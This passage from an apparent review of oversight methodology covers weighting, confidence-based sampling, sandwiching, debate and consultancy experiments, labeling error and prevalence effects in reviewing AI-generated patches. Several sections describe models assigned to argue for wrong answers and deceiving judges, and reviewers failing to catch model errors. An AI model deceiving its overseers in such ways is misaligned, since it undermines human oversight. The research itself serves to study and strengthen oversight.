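4. Weight each result by one divided by the patch's chance of selection, which is 6 for a flagged defect and 20 for an unflagged one.

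The 100 flagged defects now represent 600 in the pool, and the 20 unflagged ones represent 400. The weighted gain is (600 × 25 + 400 × 0) / 1,000, or 15 points, which is correct. Without weights, the same data would give about 21 points. If reviewers see only some of the sound patches, the weights for those patches must also account for that second selection.

The same correction works for the AUC, with each pair of one wrong and one right output weighted by the product of the two outputs' weights. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, a paper on medical tests, found that ignoring biased sampling can severely distort the AUC and that inverse-probability weights remove the bias.

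The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted defects have a large influence on the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (100 × 6² + 20 × 20²) ≈ 86

So the 120 defects provide about as much information as 86 equally weighted ones, assuming that results vary about equally in both groups. Pinsky and Gallas explain that unequal sampling makes the corrected estimates less precise for a fixed number of diseased patients, but brings in more diseased patients for a fixed study size. In the example, checking 6,167 unselected patches would have found only about 62 defects, so the stratified sample provides more information.

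Finding 86 defects without flags would require checking about 8,600 patches. The stratified design cuts that by only a little more than a quarter, despite the sixfold rise in prevalence. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining work goes into finding the 20 unflagged defects. A different split would hardly help, because five flagged defects for every unflagged one is already close to the most efficient ratio for this critic. A better critic would help much more. If the flagged patches contained 90 of every 100 defects, about 3,100 checks would give the same precision.

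If the researcher skips the unflagged patches, weighting can't correct for the omission, because those patches had no chance of selection. Including only a few unflagged defects isn't much better. If the researcher checks all 1,000 flagged patches in a pool of 10,000 and one in ten of the others, they will find about 60 flagged defects and 4 unflagged ones. After weighting, those 64 defects give about as much precision as 22 equally weighted ones, and the number of unflagged defects in the sample could easily be anywhere from one to eight.

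The researcher should report the gain for each group as well as the weighted average. Even 20 unflagged defects give only a rough estimate of the gain in that group. If eight reviewers judge each defect in each condition and the gain has a standard deviation of 15 points across defects, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way, so an estimated gain of zero would not rule out a useful benefit. Labels must also be very accurate, because wrongly marking even 1% of the 4,500 unflagged patches as defective would add more false defects than there are real ones.

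### When the model is unsure

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows the benefits and limits of selecting questions by low confidence. The researchers started with questions from nine sources, covering science, reading comprehension, logic puzzles, factual search and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. They dropped one source, a set of short factual questions, because OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly, leaving too little room for people to improve on the model. The main results therefore don't include errors as rare as those in the patch example.

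GPT-5-mini answered each of the remaining 1,586 questions 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers then took the tenth of the questions from each source with the lowest confidence (a fifth for one source), which gave 191 questions. Selecting within each source was sensible because the hardest sources would probably have dominated a sample chosen by lowest confidence overall.

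They reported results for 122 of these questions and used the rest to set up their methods. GPT-5-mini got 62.3% of the 122 wrong, twice its 31.1% error rate on a test sample from the full set.

One group of participants answered the questions unaided. Another saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. This raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own score.

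| | Questions | Unaided | With the AI's two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the 46 questions the AI got right. The gain on the other 76 questions was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 12.7 points). When the AI's main answer was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Some of the small gain on those 76 questions may have come from the AI's second suggestion, which was sometimes correct.

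The assistance also did some harm that is not visible in the average. The researchers found 15 questions on which neither suggestion was right and the assistance misled participants, although most unaided participants had answered correctly. Some of these questions were tedious, such as deeply nested logical expressions, and participants seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut.

These accuracies differ from catch rates because a participant who rejected a wrong suggestion and then gave a different wrong answer scored nothing, although a reviewer who only has to accept or reject would have caught the error. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time.

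The 191 questions contain only about a quarter of the AI's 474 errors on the full set. Nobody received assistance on the other questions, so weighting can't show whether assistance would have helped people notice the errors the AI made more confidently.

Selection by confidence failed on the three sources with questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. On these questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. In the final results, 3 of its 17 low-confidence answers to them were wrong (18%), compared with 23% of all its answers to them. Before relying on confidence, researchers should check on a small labeled sample from each kind of task that low-confidence answers are wrong more often than answers overall.

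Experimenters should also test the selection code before recruiting anyone. In this study, the researchers discovered afterwards that they had handled ties inconsistently for 14 questions. They left the mistake in place because correcting it would have changed the selection and required new participants.

### Evidence helped, and verdicts misled

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also selected by low confidence and compared nine forms of assistance. It used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to users. A second model searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran this fact-checker 50 times per sentence and defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority.

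The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. These 280 sentences make up 15% of the set and contain about 111 of the fact-checker's 236 errors. The other 125 or so errors are among the 1,638 sentences on which it was more confident. This split is similar to the one in the patch example.

Separate groups of about 70 crowdworkers then judged low-confidence sentences, and each group saw a different part of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the share of correct judgments for three groups. Each judgment was either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a crowdworker who was right where the fact-checker was wrong had in effect caught its error.

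| What participants saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Evidence alone mainly helped participants avoid mistakes where the fact-checker was right. The share of errors they caught rose by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more where the fact-checker was right, but made participants significantly worse where it was wrong. A fourth group saw a simple form of debate, with two outputs supporting opposite verdicts, which had no clear effect either way.

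The overall benefit of showing evidence is uncertain. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly beat no assistance, but its p-value of 0.023 would not meet the threshold of about 0.006 required after correcting for nine comparisons. In a later round with more practiced participants, people without help were right about 74.1% of the same 280 sentences, and evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing participants everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

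The choice of sentences also affects which explanation appears best. On the 280 uncertain sentences, evidence alone gave the highest accuracy. If the rates in the table stayed the same but the fact-checker were right 87.7% of the time, as it is on the whole set, accuracy would be about 77% with evidence alone and about 81% with the version that has reasoning and verdicts. That version would then give higher accuracy but still make people miss more errors. The rates probably wouldn't stay exactly the same, but Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of assistance did better than evidence alone when confidence was higher.

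A low-confidence sample needs no correction if a development team plans to have people review only the outputs the model is unsure about, because those are the outputs its reviewers will see. Jain and colleagues proposed this arrangement, with the AI deciding every case where it is confident. It raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3% with unaided people and to 91.3% with people who saw the evidence. A team using it would still need another way to catch confident errors, which in this case were more than half of the model's errors.

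### Keeping a scarce set of errors useful

Readers can judge a selected sample only if they know how the researcher selected it, and studies often leave this out. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 radiology studies, found that 34 had chosen cases by criteria beyond the disease itself. Of those 34, 11 had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and only 18 explicitly described how they selected cases. A study of patches should report the size of the original pool, the selection rule, and, for each group, the number of outputs and their chance of being selected.

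Natural errors are hard to collect, so teams will want to reuse them. But if developers improve the explanations by studying the errors on which those explanations failed, the next test will show progress that may not extend to new errors. The FDA discourages reusing test cases for this reason. For teams that reuse them anyway, it recommends drawing each test at random from a growing collection, limiting how often any case can appear, recruiting new readers each time, and keeping the cases away from developers. It also asks for separate results on cases that have never appeared in a test. If explanations help much more with reused errors than with new ones, the developers have probably tuned the explanations to the test.

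## Sandwiching, and how to know which outputs are wrong

A researcher can show planted or over-sampled errors to reviewers of any skill, but sandwiching is for studying reviewers who are worse at the task than the model. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who oversee it and that of the experts who score the result.

As Bowman and colleagues describe it, following Cotra's 2021 proposal, a full project has four steps:

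1. The researchers choose a task for which the model has most of the necessary knowledge, but which it doesn't do reliably when simply asked.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question, prompt or retrain it, but they can't consult experts or anything experts have written.
3. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts judge the result.
4. The researchers change the method of oversight and start again, until they know whether any version of it works and how harmful its failures are.

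In their example, which comes from Cotra, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. Doctors check the advice at the end. They hope to find a method that non-experts can rely on at the first attempt, since there may one day be no experts who can do step 3.

The coding model in the example is too good at its ordinary work for sandwiching. A researcher would have to give it harder issues, such as ones where a third of its patches are defective, and recruit reviewers with only a year or two of programming experience. The project's maintainers could act as the experts. A set of 150 of these harder patches would contain about 50 defects, while it takes 5,000 ordinary patches to get that many. Sandwiching reproduces the problem of the weaker reviewer, but with a third of the patches defective, errors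 are no longer rare, and they may differ from the occasional slips in routine patches.

### A chat assistant that was wrong two times in five

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Five people used it to answer 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another five used it to answer 100 questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on stories of around 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, which is too short to read the whole story. Everyone then answered 100 different questions without the model.

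| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model at its best and 18 to 28 points higher than they did alone. This was an encouraging result in 2022, because people oversaw the model only by talking with it. It is weaker evidence about catching errors, because the averages don't show how often people rejected the model's answer when it was wrong.

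Participants were also overconfident. The researchers combined several people's answers into a vote weighted by confidence. On 84 of the exam questions, this vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Two design choices make the result harder to generalize. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better alone than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions), because the design requires participants who know less than the model. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model is no help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which reviewers seldom learn in ordinary use. Accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, so the feedback probably taught people little about the subjects, but it could have taught them early on how far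 to trust the model.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In their paper on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants had sent none. If cross-examining the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have led to better answers. The researchers therefore suspect that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The stories, where participants could seldom know the answer in advance, showed no such pattern.

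Longer conversations may just reflect harder questions, so the transcripts are inconclusive. A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose each participant either knew the answer to an exam question or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known about 43% of the answers. If they then accepted the model's answer to the other 57% of questions, and the model was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 75.6%. The actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since a model is probably less accurate on questions that people find hard, and skilled prompting may have made up for that. Still, the strategy could explain most of the gain even if no participant found a fault in the model's reasoning.

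### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

To make the strategy less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, the invented language. Their main experiment had 106 participants and 48 questions with two possible answers each. GPT-4 got 36 of the questions right (75%) and 12 wrong. For each question, participants

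1. stated how likely they thought each answer was,
2. read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time",
3. stated their probabilities again,
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

Half the participants also received research guidance in step 2, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

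After about 16 hours of research each, people with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer unread.

The guidance may even have done some harm. Both groups moved toward GPT-4's answer by the same amount when it was wrong, but the group with guidance moved less when it was right. In the patch example, this would mean that the guidance made people trust sound work less without helping them catch more errors. One reason is that the guidance was mediocre. For the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

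The more troubling result is that online research made people surer of GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several participants said they took finding no contradiction as support for the answer. That is reasonable up to a point. For example, if people find a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, mistakenly, for 5% of right ones, someone who starts out 75% sure of an answer should become about 80% sure after finding no contradiction and drop to 33% after finding one. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall, in this example from 75% to about 66%, but in the experiment it rose.

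Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports existing beliefs. Alternatively, the most accessible sources may have been misleading on these 12 questions, which might also be why GPT-4 got them wrong. Twelve errors are too few to tell these two explanations apart, especially since the questions varied much more in difficulty than the participants did in skill.

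An earlier experiment by the same team gives some reason to think that explanations presenting both sides can help. In this experiment, reported in the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, 192 people each discussed four questions with a model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments improved accuracy where the model's own answer was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, again no better than the model's 75%.

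### An adviser that is wrong half the time

GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions in the main experiment. If it had been wrong on 24, the experiment would have had equal power for right and wrong answers. A model as good as the one in the patch example would make half an error on average in 48 questions. Many oversight experiments therefore tell the adviser which answer to defend, so that it is wrong half the time.

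Recchia and colleagues point out that this removes one possible reason people miss errors, which is justified trust. Someone who knows that a model is nearly always right has good reason to trust it, and may overlook an error as a result. An adviser that is wrong half the time deserves no such trust. A patch with a given warning sign is also much less likely to be defective when errors are rare. If an oddity appears in 30% of defective patches and 5% of sound ones, a patch that has it is 86% likely to be defective when half of all patches are, but only about 6% likely when 1% are. A method that works when half of patches are defective may therefore fail when 1% are, even if reviewers notice the same things.

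The best-known experiments with such advisers compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and a judge, the equivalent of a reviewer, asks the adviser questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role, most of them members of a university debate team. The judge had to answer a question about a story without reading it, while the debaters or the consultant had the full text and could reveal short quotations. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants,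 debate no longer had an advantage.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with stronger models as debaters and consultants. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In a further test with a language model as the judge, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did.

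These are good results for debate, but they depend on a consultant who is wrong half the time. Accepting everything such a consultant says scores 50%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case, to represent a model that has learned to sound truthful without being truthful. They note that real models may be right more often.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. The judges were language models, and the consultant was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but did slightly worse when the answer was right. Code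 review has the same trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline when the consultant is wrong half the time.

They also found that judges did worse on wrong answers the consultant had chosen than on wrong answers the researchers had assigned. They attribute this to a model choosing wrong answers on harder questions, while researchers assign them regardless of difficulty. An assigned wrong answer is in effect a planted error, so planted errors were easier to catch here than natural ones.

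Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy by selecting existing conversations in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own choice. This restored the natural errors, but because the conversations weren't new, the judges had no more reason to believe the consultant than before. Recchia and colleagues included both natural errors and participants who knew that the model was usually right in their main experiment. Recchia and colleagues were not aware of any published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

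*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a newer format in which no model has to defend an answer it considers false. One model proposes an answer and another criticizes it, and the comparison condition leaves out the critic. For patches, this would mean comparing the model's own rationale with the same rationale plus a critique.

The researcher can't assume that reviewers will discover how accurate the adviser is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant then persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback the figures were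 38% and 48%, so people hadn't learned which assistant to trust. Michael and colleagues gave their judges such feedback after every session, while Khan and colleagues gave theirs none after the initial training. A researcher who withholds feedback to keep conditions close to ordinary use should tell reviewers truthfully how often the model is right, if reviewers in ordinary use would know this.

### When no expert is better than the model

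Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and such experts are becoming hard to find in some fields. *TheoPhysEval* concludes that leading AI agents now match world experts at concrete calculations, even in specialized areas of theoretical physics. If no available expert can check the outputs better than the model can, researchers need another way to find out which ones are wrong.

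One option is to keep reviewers from seeing information that settles the question. Michael et al. and Khan et al. did this by hiding the story, so anyone who had read it could serve as the expert. This method works however capable the model is. In software, a researcher could show reviewers old patches to an open-source project, with the project only as it was at the time, and look up which patches the developers later had to repair. However, these reviewers lack information, whereas a reviewer facing a superior model may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Khan et al. add that their debates depended on quotations the judge knew were genuine. Without them, a debater on the wrong side could have invented a different story.

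Carro and colleagues tested debate using debaters who knew more than the judges about obscure technologies, without hiding anything from the judges. The study's five experiments with people had 507 participants, each of whom judged one case. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. So debate can help when debaters simply know more than judges, although these judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

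A researcher can also start from the answer and write the question to fit it. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The person who writes such a problem knows the equation because they used it to draw the curve, but a solver has to work backward. None of the five agents solved it. A question built this way may have other defensible answers that its writer never considered.

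For programs, hidden tests are the most practical substitute for an expert. The model and the reviewers see one set of tests, and the researcher withholds another. When a patch fails a hidden test, anyone can run the failing input to check the label, even if they couldn't write the patch themselves. Passing the hidden tests is weaker evidence, because they cover only situations that somebody thought of. A hidden test can also check for behavior that the issue didn't specify, as some of the stricter tests in Shen and colleagues' study did, and then a correct patch gets labeled defective.

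A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, whether or not any person could have found the proof. As *TheoPhysEval* notes, AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI released a formal proof of that result. In a study of explanations, reviewers could judge an ordinary written argument for a mathematical claim while the researcher uses a formal proof to label the claim true or false. If nobody has formally proved or disproved the claim, it has no label and the researcher has to leave it out.

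A formal proof guarantees only the statement that somebody formalized. Suppose a scheduling program's specification says that two classes overlap if one starts no later than the other ends. A program could provably satisfy this specification and still merge back-to-back classes, which the users didn't want. A person has to compare the formal statement with what the users meant, but this is usually much easier than checking the whole proof.

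Later outcomes, such as outages or reverted patches, can reveal wrong outputs without depending on anyone's expertise at the time of review, but they miss so many defects that they work best in addition to tests.

### Models as reviewers and as graders

Kenton and colleagues used weaker models in place of human reviewers, which made it possible to run nine tasks with 128 questions each under many conditions. If the reviewer is a weak model and the model under review is somewhat stronger, people may still know enough to act as the experts.

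But weak models don't necessarily respond to explanations as people do. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but had mixed effects on models acting as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Models also started with far higher scores than people, which left them less room to improve. Experiments with models are a cheap way to find faults in a procedure before recruiting anyone, but they can't establish that an explanation helps human reviewers.

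The other role is to decide which outputs are wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on 120 recorded tasks by AI agents. In ten of the tasks on which both human annotators independently agreed, an agent had committed to an action prematurely. Two model judges passed all ten, while the benchmark's automatic scoring marked all ten as failures. The strongest judge became too strict when it was given the policy that the agents were supposed to follow. On one of the three questions it answered about each task, it then scored 0.46, while always answering "compliant" would have scored 0.69.

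Using several such judges doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same defects. Studies of explanations carry a further risk, because a model similar to the judge may have written the explanations. If both models miss the same defect, the explanation will describe the patch as sound, the judge will agree, and a reviewer's correct rejection of the patch will count as a false alarm.

### When the experts are the ones who are wrong

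The experts who supplied problems for *TheoPhysEval* were well placed to know the answers, since many had adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. Yet most of GPT-6 Astra's apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the experts' solutions. When the model had internet access, only one of its 50 answers still counted as wrong after the corrections. Even that one, for the problem with the curve, is debatable, because the paper concedes that the solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

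The evaluators asked for numerical answers wherever they could, so that no language model would have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. After the final runs, an automated analysis still found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the grading now allows for the different conventions the agents chose. Numerical answers are easy to compare, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the solver made a mistake or understood the question differently.

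Michael and colleagues had similar trouble with simple questions about stories. They kept only questions that every careful annotator had answered correctly, but the debaters, who had read the stories, still rated the official answer as probably or definitely wrong in 3% of cases and as arguable in another 10%. The judges had to choose the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, which isn't always the true one.

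Mistakes like these matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose experts label 10,000 patches from the model in the example, 100 of which are defective. They catch 80% of the defective patches and wrongly fail 1% of the sound ones, which would be impressive.

| | Really defective | Really sound |
|---|---|---|
| Experts mark it wrong | 80 | 99 |
| Experts mark it right | 20 | 9,801 |

The experts have marked 179 patches as wrong, and 99 of them, or 55%, are sound. A researcher who uses these 179 as the set of errors will mostly be measuring how often reviewers reject sound patches. Without explanations, reviewers reject 30% of the 80 real defects and 5% of the 99 sound patches, so the catch rate appears to be 16%. With explanations, they reject 45% and 7%, and it appears to be 24%. The true gain of 15 points has shrunk to about 8. In general,

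measured gain = s × (gain on real errors) + (1 − s) × (rise in false-alarm rate),

where s is the share of the labeled errors that are real, here 80/179 or 45%.

The smaller gain is also harder to detect. By the basic formula for sample size, detecting a rise from 16% to 24% takes about 410 judgments per group instead of 160. A study planned for the true effect would probably miss the smaller gain, and the researcher might conclude that the explanations don't work.

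Better detection of defects would hardly help. If the experts found all 100, half of the labeled errors would still be sound patches. Reducing how often they fail sound patches matters more. If they wrongly failed 0.1% of sound patches instead of 1%, 89% of the labeled errors would be real and the measured gain would be about 13.6 points. Labels are also more reliable when defects are more common. If half of the patches were defective, about 99% of those the original experts marked wrong would be real errors. Sandwiching studies on hard tasks can therefore tolerate a level of labeling error that would make a study of rare errors unreliable.

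The obvious remedy is to have a second expert review the 179 patches marked wrong, rather than all 10,000. If the second expert had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, they would confirm 64 of the real defects and only one of the sound patches. In practice, an ambiguous requirement that misled the first expert may well mislead the second. If the second expert wrongly confirmed a fifth of the 99 sound patches, about 76% of the confirmed errors would be real and the measured gain would be about 12 points.

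Requiring two experts to agree also discards 36 of the 100 real defects, probably the subtlest ones. When the experts disagree about a patch, the researcher can ask the one who calls it defective for an input on which it fails, rather than dropping the patch. Someone else can then run the program on that input and check the result. Any remaining dispute is usually about what the program was supposed to do, and the people who requested the change can often settle it. If they can't, the patch belongs in neither group.

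Rechecking the apparent errors can't recover the 20 defects that the experts missed, because those are among the 9,821 patches marked as right. A random check of 500 of these patches would find about one. The missed defects barely affect the measured false-alarm rate, but without them the study provides no evidence about the defects that are hardest to see. *TheoPhysEval* has the same limitation, because if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check.

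One can also correct the measured gain instead of the labels. With s at 45% and a 2-point rise in the false-alarm rate, the formula converts the measured gain of 7.8 points back to 15. But the correction more than doubles the width of the confidence interval, and estimating s requires carefully rechecking at least a sample of the labels. The correction also assumes that reviewers treat the wrongly failed patches like any other sound ones. Reviewers may well reject these patches more often, because whatever misled the experts could mislead them too.

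This assumption fails badly if the experts see the explanations before they label the patches. Suppose the explanations are critiques, and the 99 sound patches that the experts wrongly fail all have critiques that describe nonexistent bugs. Reviewers who read the same critiques might reject 40% of these patches instead of 5%. The measured gain would then be about 26 points, and much of it would come from reviewers and experts believing the same false claims. The experts should therefore label every patch without seeing its explanation or knowing how reviewers judged it. If a reviewer's objection later suggests that a label is wrong, the experts should reexamine it under the same conditions, along with some undisputed labels.

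## Setting how often errors appear

Oversight experiments often make half of the outputs wrong so that they need far fewer reviews. But the rarer errors are, the larger the share of them that people miss. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%. The volunteers weren't experts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that such a study needs thousands of images to include even a handful of targets, which is more than any radiologist could read in an afternoon.

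Experts show the effect too. Researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal workload over about nine months. Radiologists there missed 30% of these cancers, while a group that read all 100 mammograms in one session missed 12%, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

### Road hazards in a third of a second

In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022), Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe showed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian or a braking car. In one session 50% of the clips had a hazard, and in another 4% did. The 16 participants missed 18.2% of the hazards when they were common and 39.7% when they were rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity did not change significantly (d′ was 2.31 when hazards were common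 and 2.53 when they were rare), so the drivers had mainly raised their threshold for reporting a hazard.

Four more experiments, each with new participants, varied the conditions.

| Condition | Hazards in | Missed when rarer | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 4% or 50% | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| The same, with a chance to correct each answer | 4% or 50% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
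| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 4% or 50% | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| No feedback on individual clips | 4% or 50% | 26.6% | 23.6% |
| Feedback after every clip | 1% or 10% | 56.9% | 36.6% |

Letting people correct their answers made little difference, so most of the misses weren't slips from pressing the same key out of habit. In the experiment with 1% and 10% hazards, half of the participants read a warning that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for them, but it made no significant difference. The 56.9% figure is imprecise because each person saw only five hazards at that prevalence, so a single miss changed their rate by 20 percentage points.

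*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People had a much higher decision threshold when targets were rare (a standardized difference of 1.8), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true average shift may be smaller, since the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Professionals did not differ detectably from novices. These searches all took seconds, so the shift could be larger or smaller for someone who spends 50 minutes on a patch.

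### Checking less can be sensible

A reviewer who becomes less suspicious when errors are rare isn't necessarily careless, because the same warning sign is then weaker evidence of a defect. Spending less time can also make sense. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check each AI draft. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. The checking time that minimizes total cost is

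5 × ln(error prevalence / 0.85%) minutes.

If half of the drafts are wrong, the worker should spend about 20 minutes on each and will find 98% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, the worker should spend less than a minute on each and will find about 15%. If fewer than 0.85% are wrong, the worker shouldn't check the drafts.

The model leaves out false alarms, but it points to a loss of effort that a threshold shift doesn't capture. A reviewer who reads for one minute instead of 20 collects less evidence, so d′ falls as well. A milder version occurs in visual search, where *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that people give up sooner when targets are rare. For long patches, where finding a defect takes sustained work, lost effort may matter more than the threshold shift.

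Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI model checked briefs drafted by another. When the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewing model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. This shows how a false belief about prevalence can cause misses just by reducing effort, though it isn't evidence about people.

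### Tiredness and trust in the machine

People also miss rare errors because of declining vigilance and complacency. Vigilance declines with time, so the longer people monitor something, the worse they get at noticing infrequent signals. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring an automated system less than one should, with failures as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* likewise separates complacency from the effect of time on task.

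The prevalence effect doesn't require complacency or tiredness. The drivers who watched the dashboard clips got no advice from a machine, so they couldn't have been complacent about it. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target at once and missed more of the rarer kind, though tiredness should have affected both.

In a study of patches, all three can occur together, and a researcher may want to know which one an explanation counteracts. To detect declining vigilance, the researcher can place defects early and late in the session equally often and compare the catch rates. Complacency is harder to isolate, but the researcher can mix patches from a strong model and a weak one and tell only half of the reviewers which model wrote each patch. If the informed reviewers miss more of the strong model's defects than the other reviewers do, trust in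 that model is the likely reason, because both groups saw the same patches at the same prevalence.

### What a threshold shift does to the results

Suppose that prevalence changes only the reviewers' threshold in the patch example, and that their d′ stays at 1.12 without explanations and 1.35 with them. When defects are common, the threshold drops by 0.78 standard deviations, close to the 0.75 shift in the first road-hazard experiment. The z-values of the catch rate and the false-alarm rate therefore both rise by 0.78.

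| | 1% of patches defective | 50% of patches defective |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate without explanations | 30% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate without explanations | 5% | 19% |
| Catch rate with explanations | 45% | 74% |
| False-alarm rate with explanations | 7% | 24% |

Giving defective patches less weight can adjust the results of a study with 50% defects for the mix of patches in ordinary use, but not for how reviewers' decisions would change if defects were rare. For 1,000 patches with 10 defects, the weighted results predict that reviewers without explanations will catch six defects and raise about 190 false alarms, when they will actually catch three and raise about 50.

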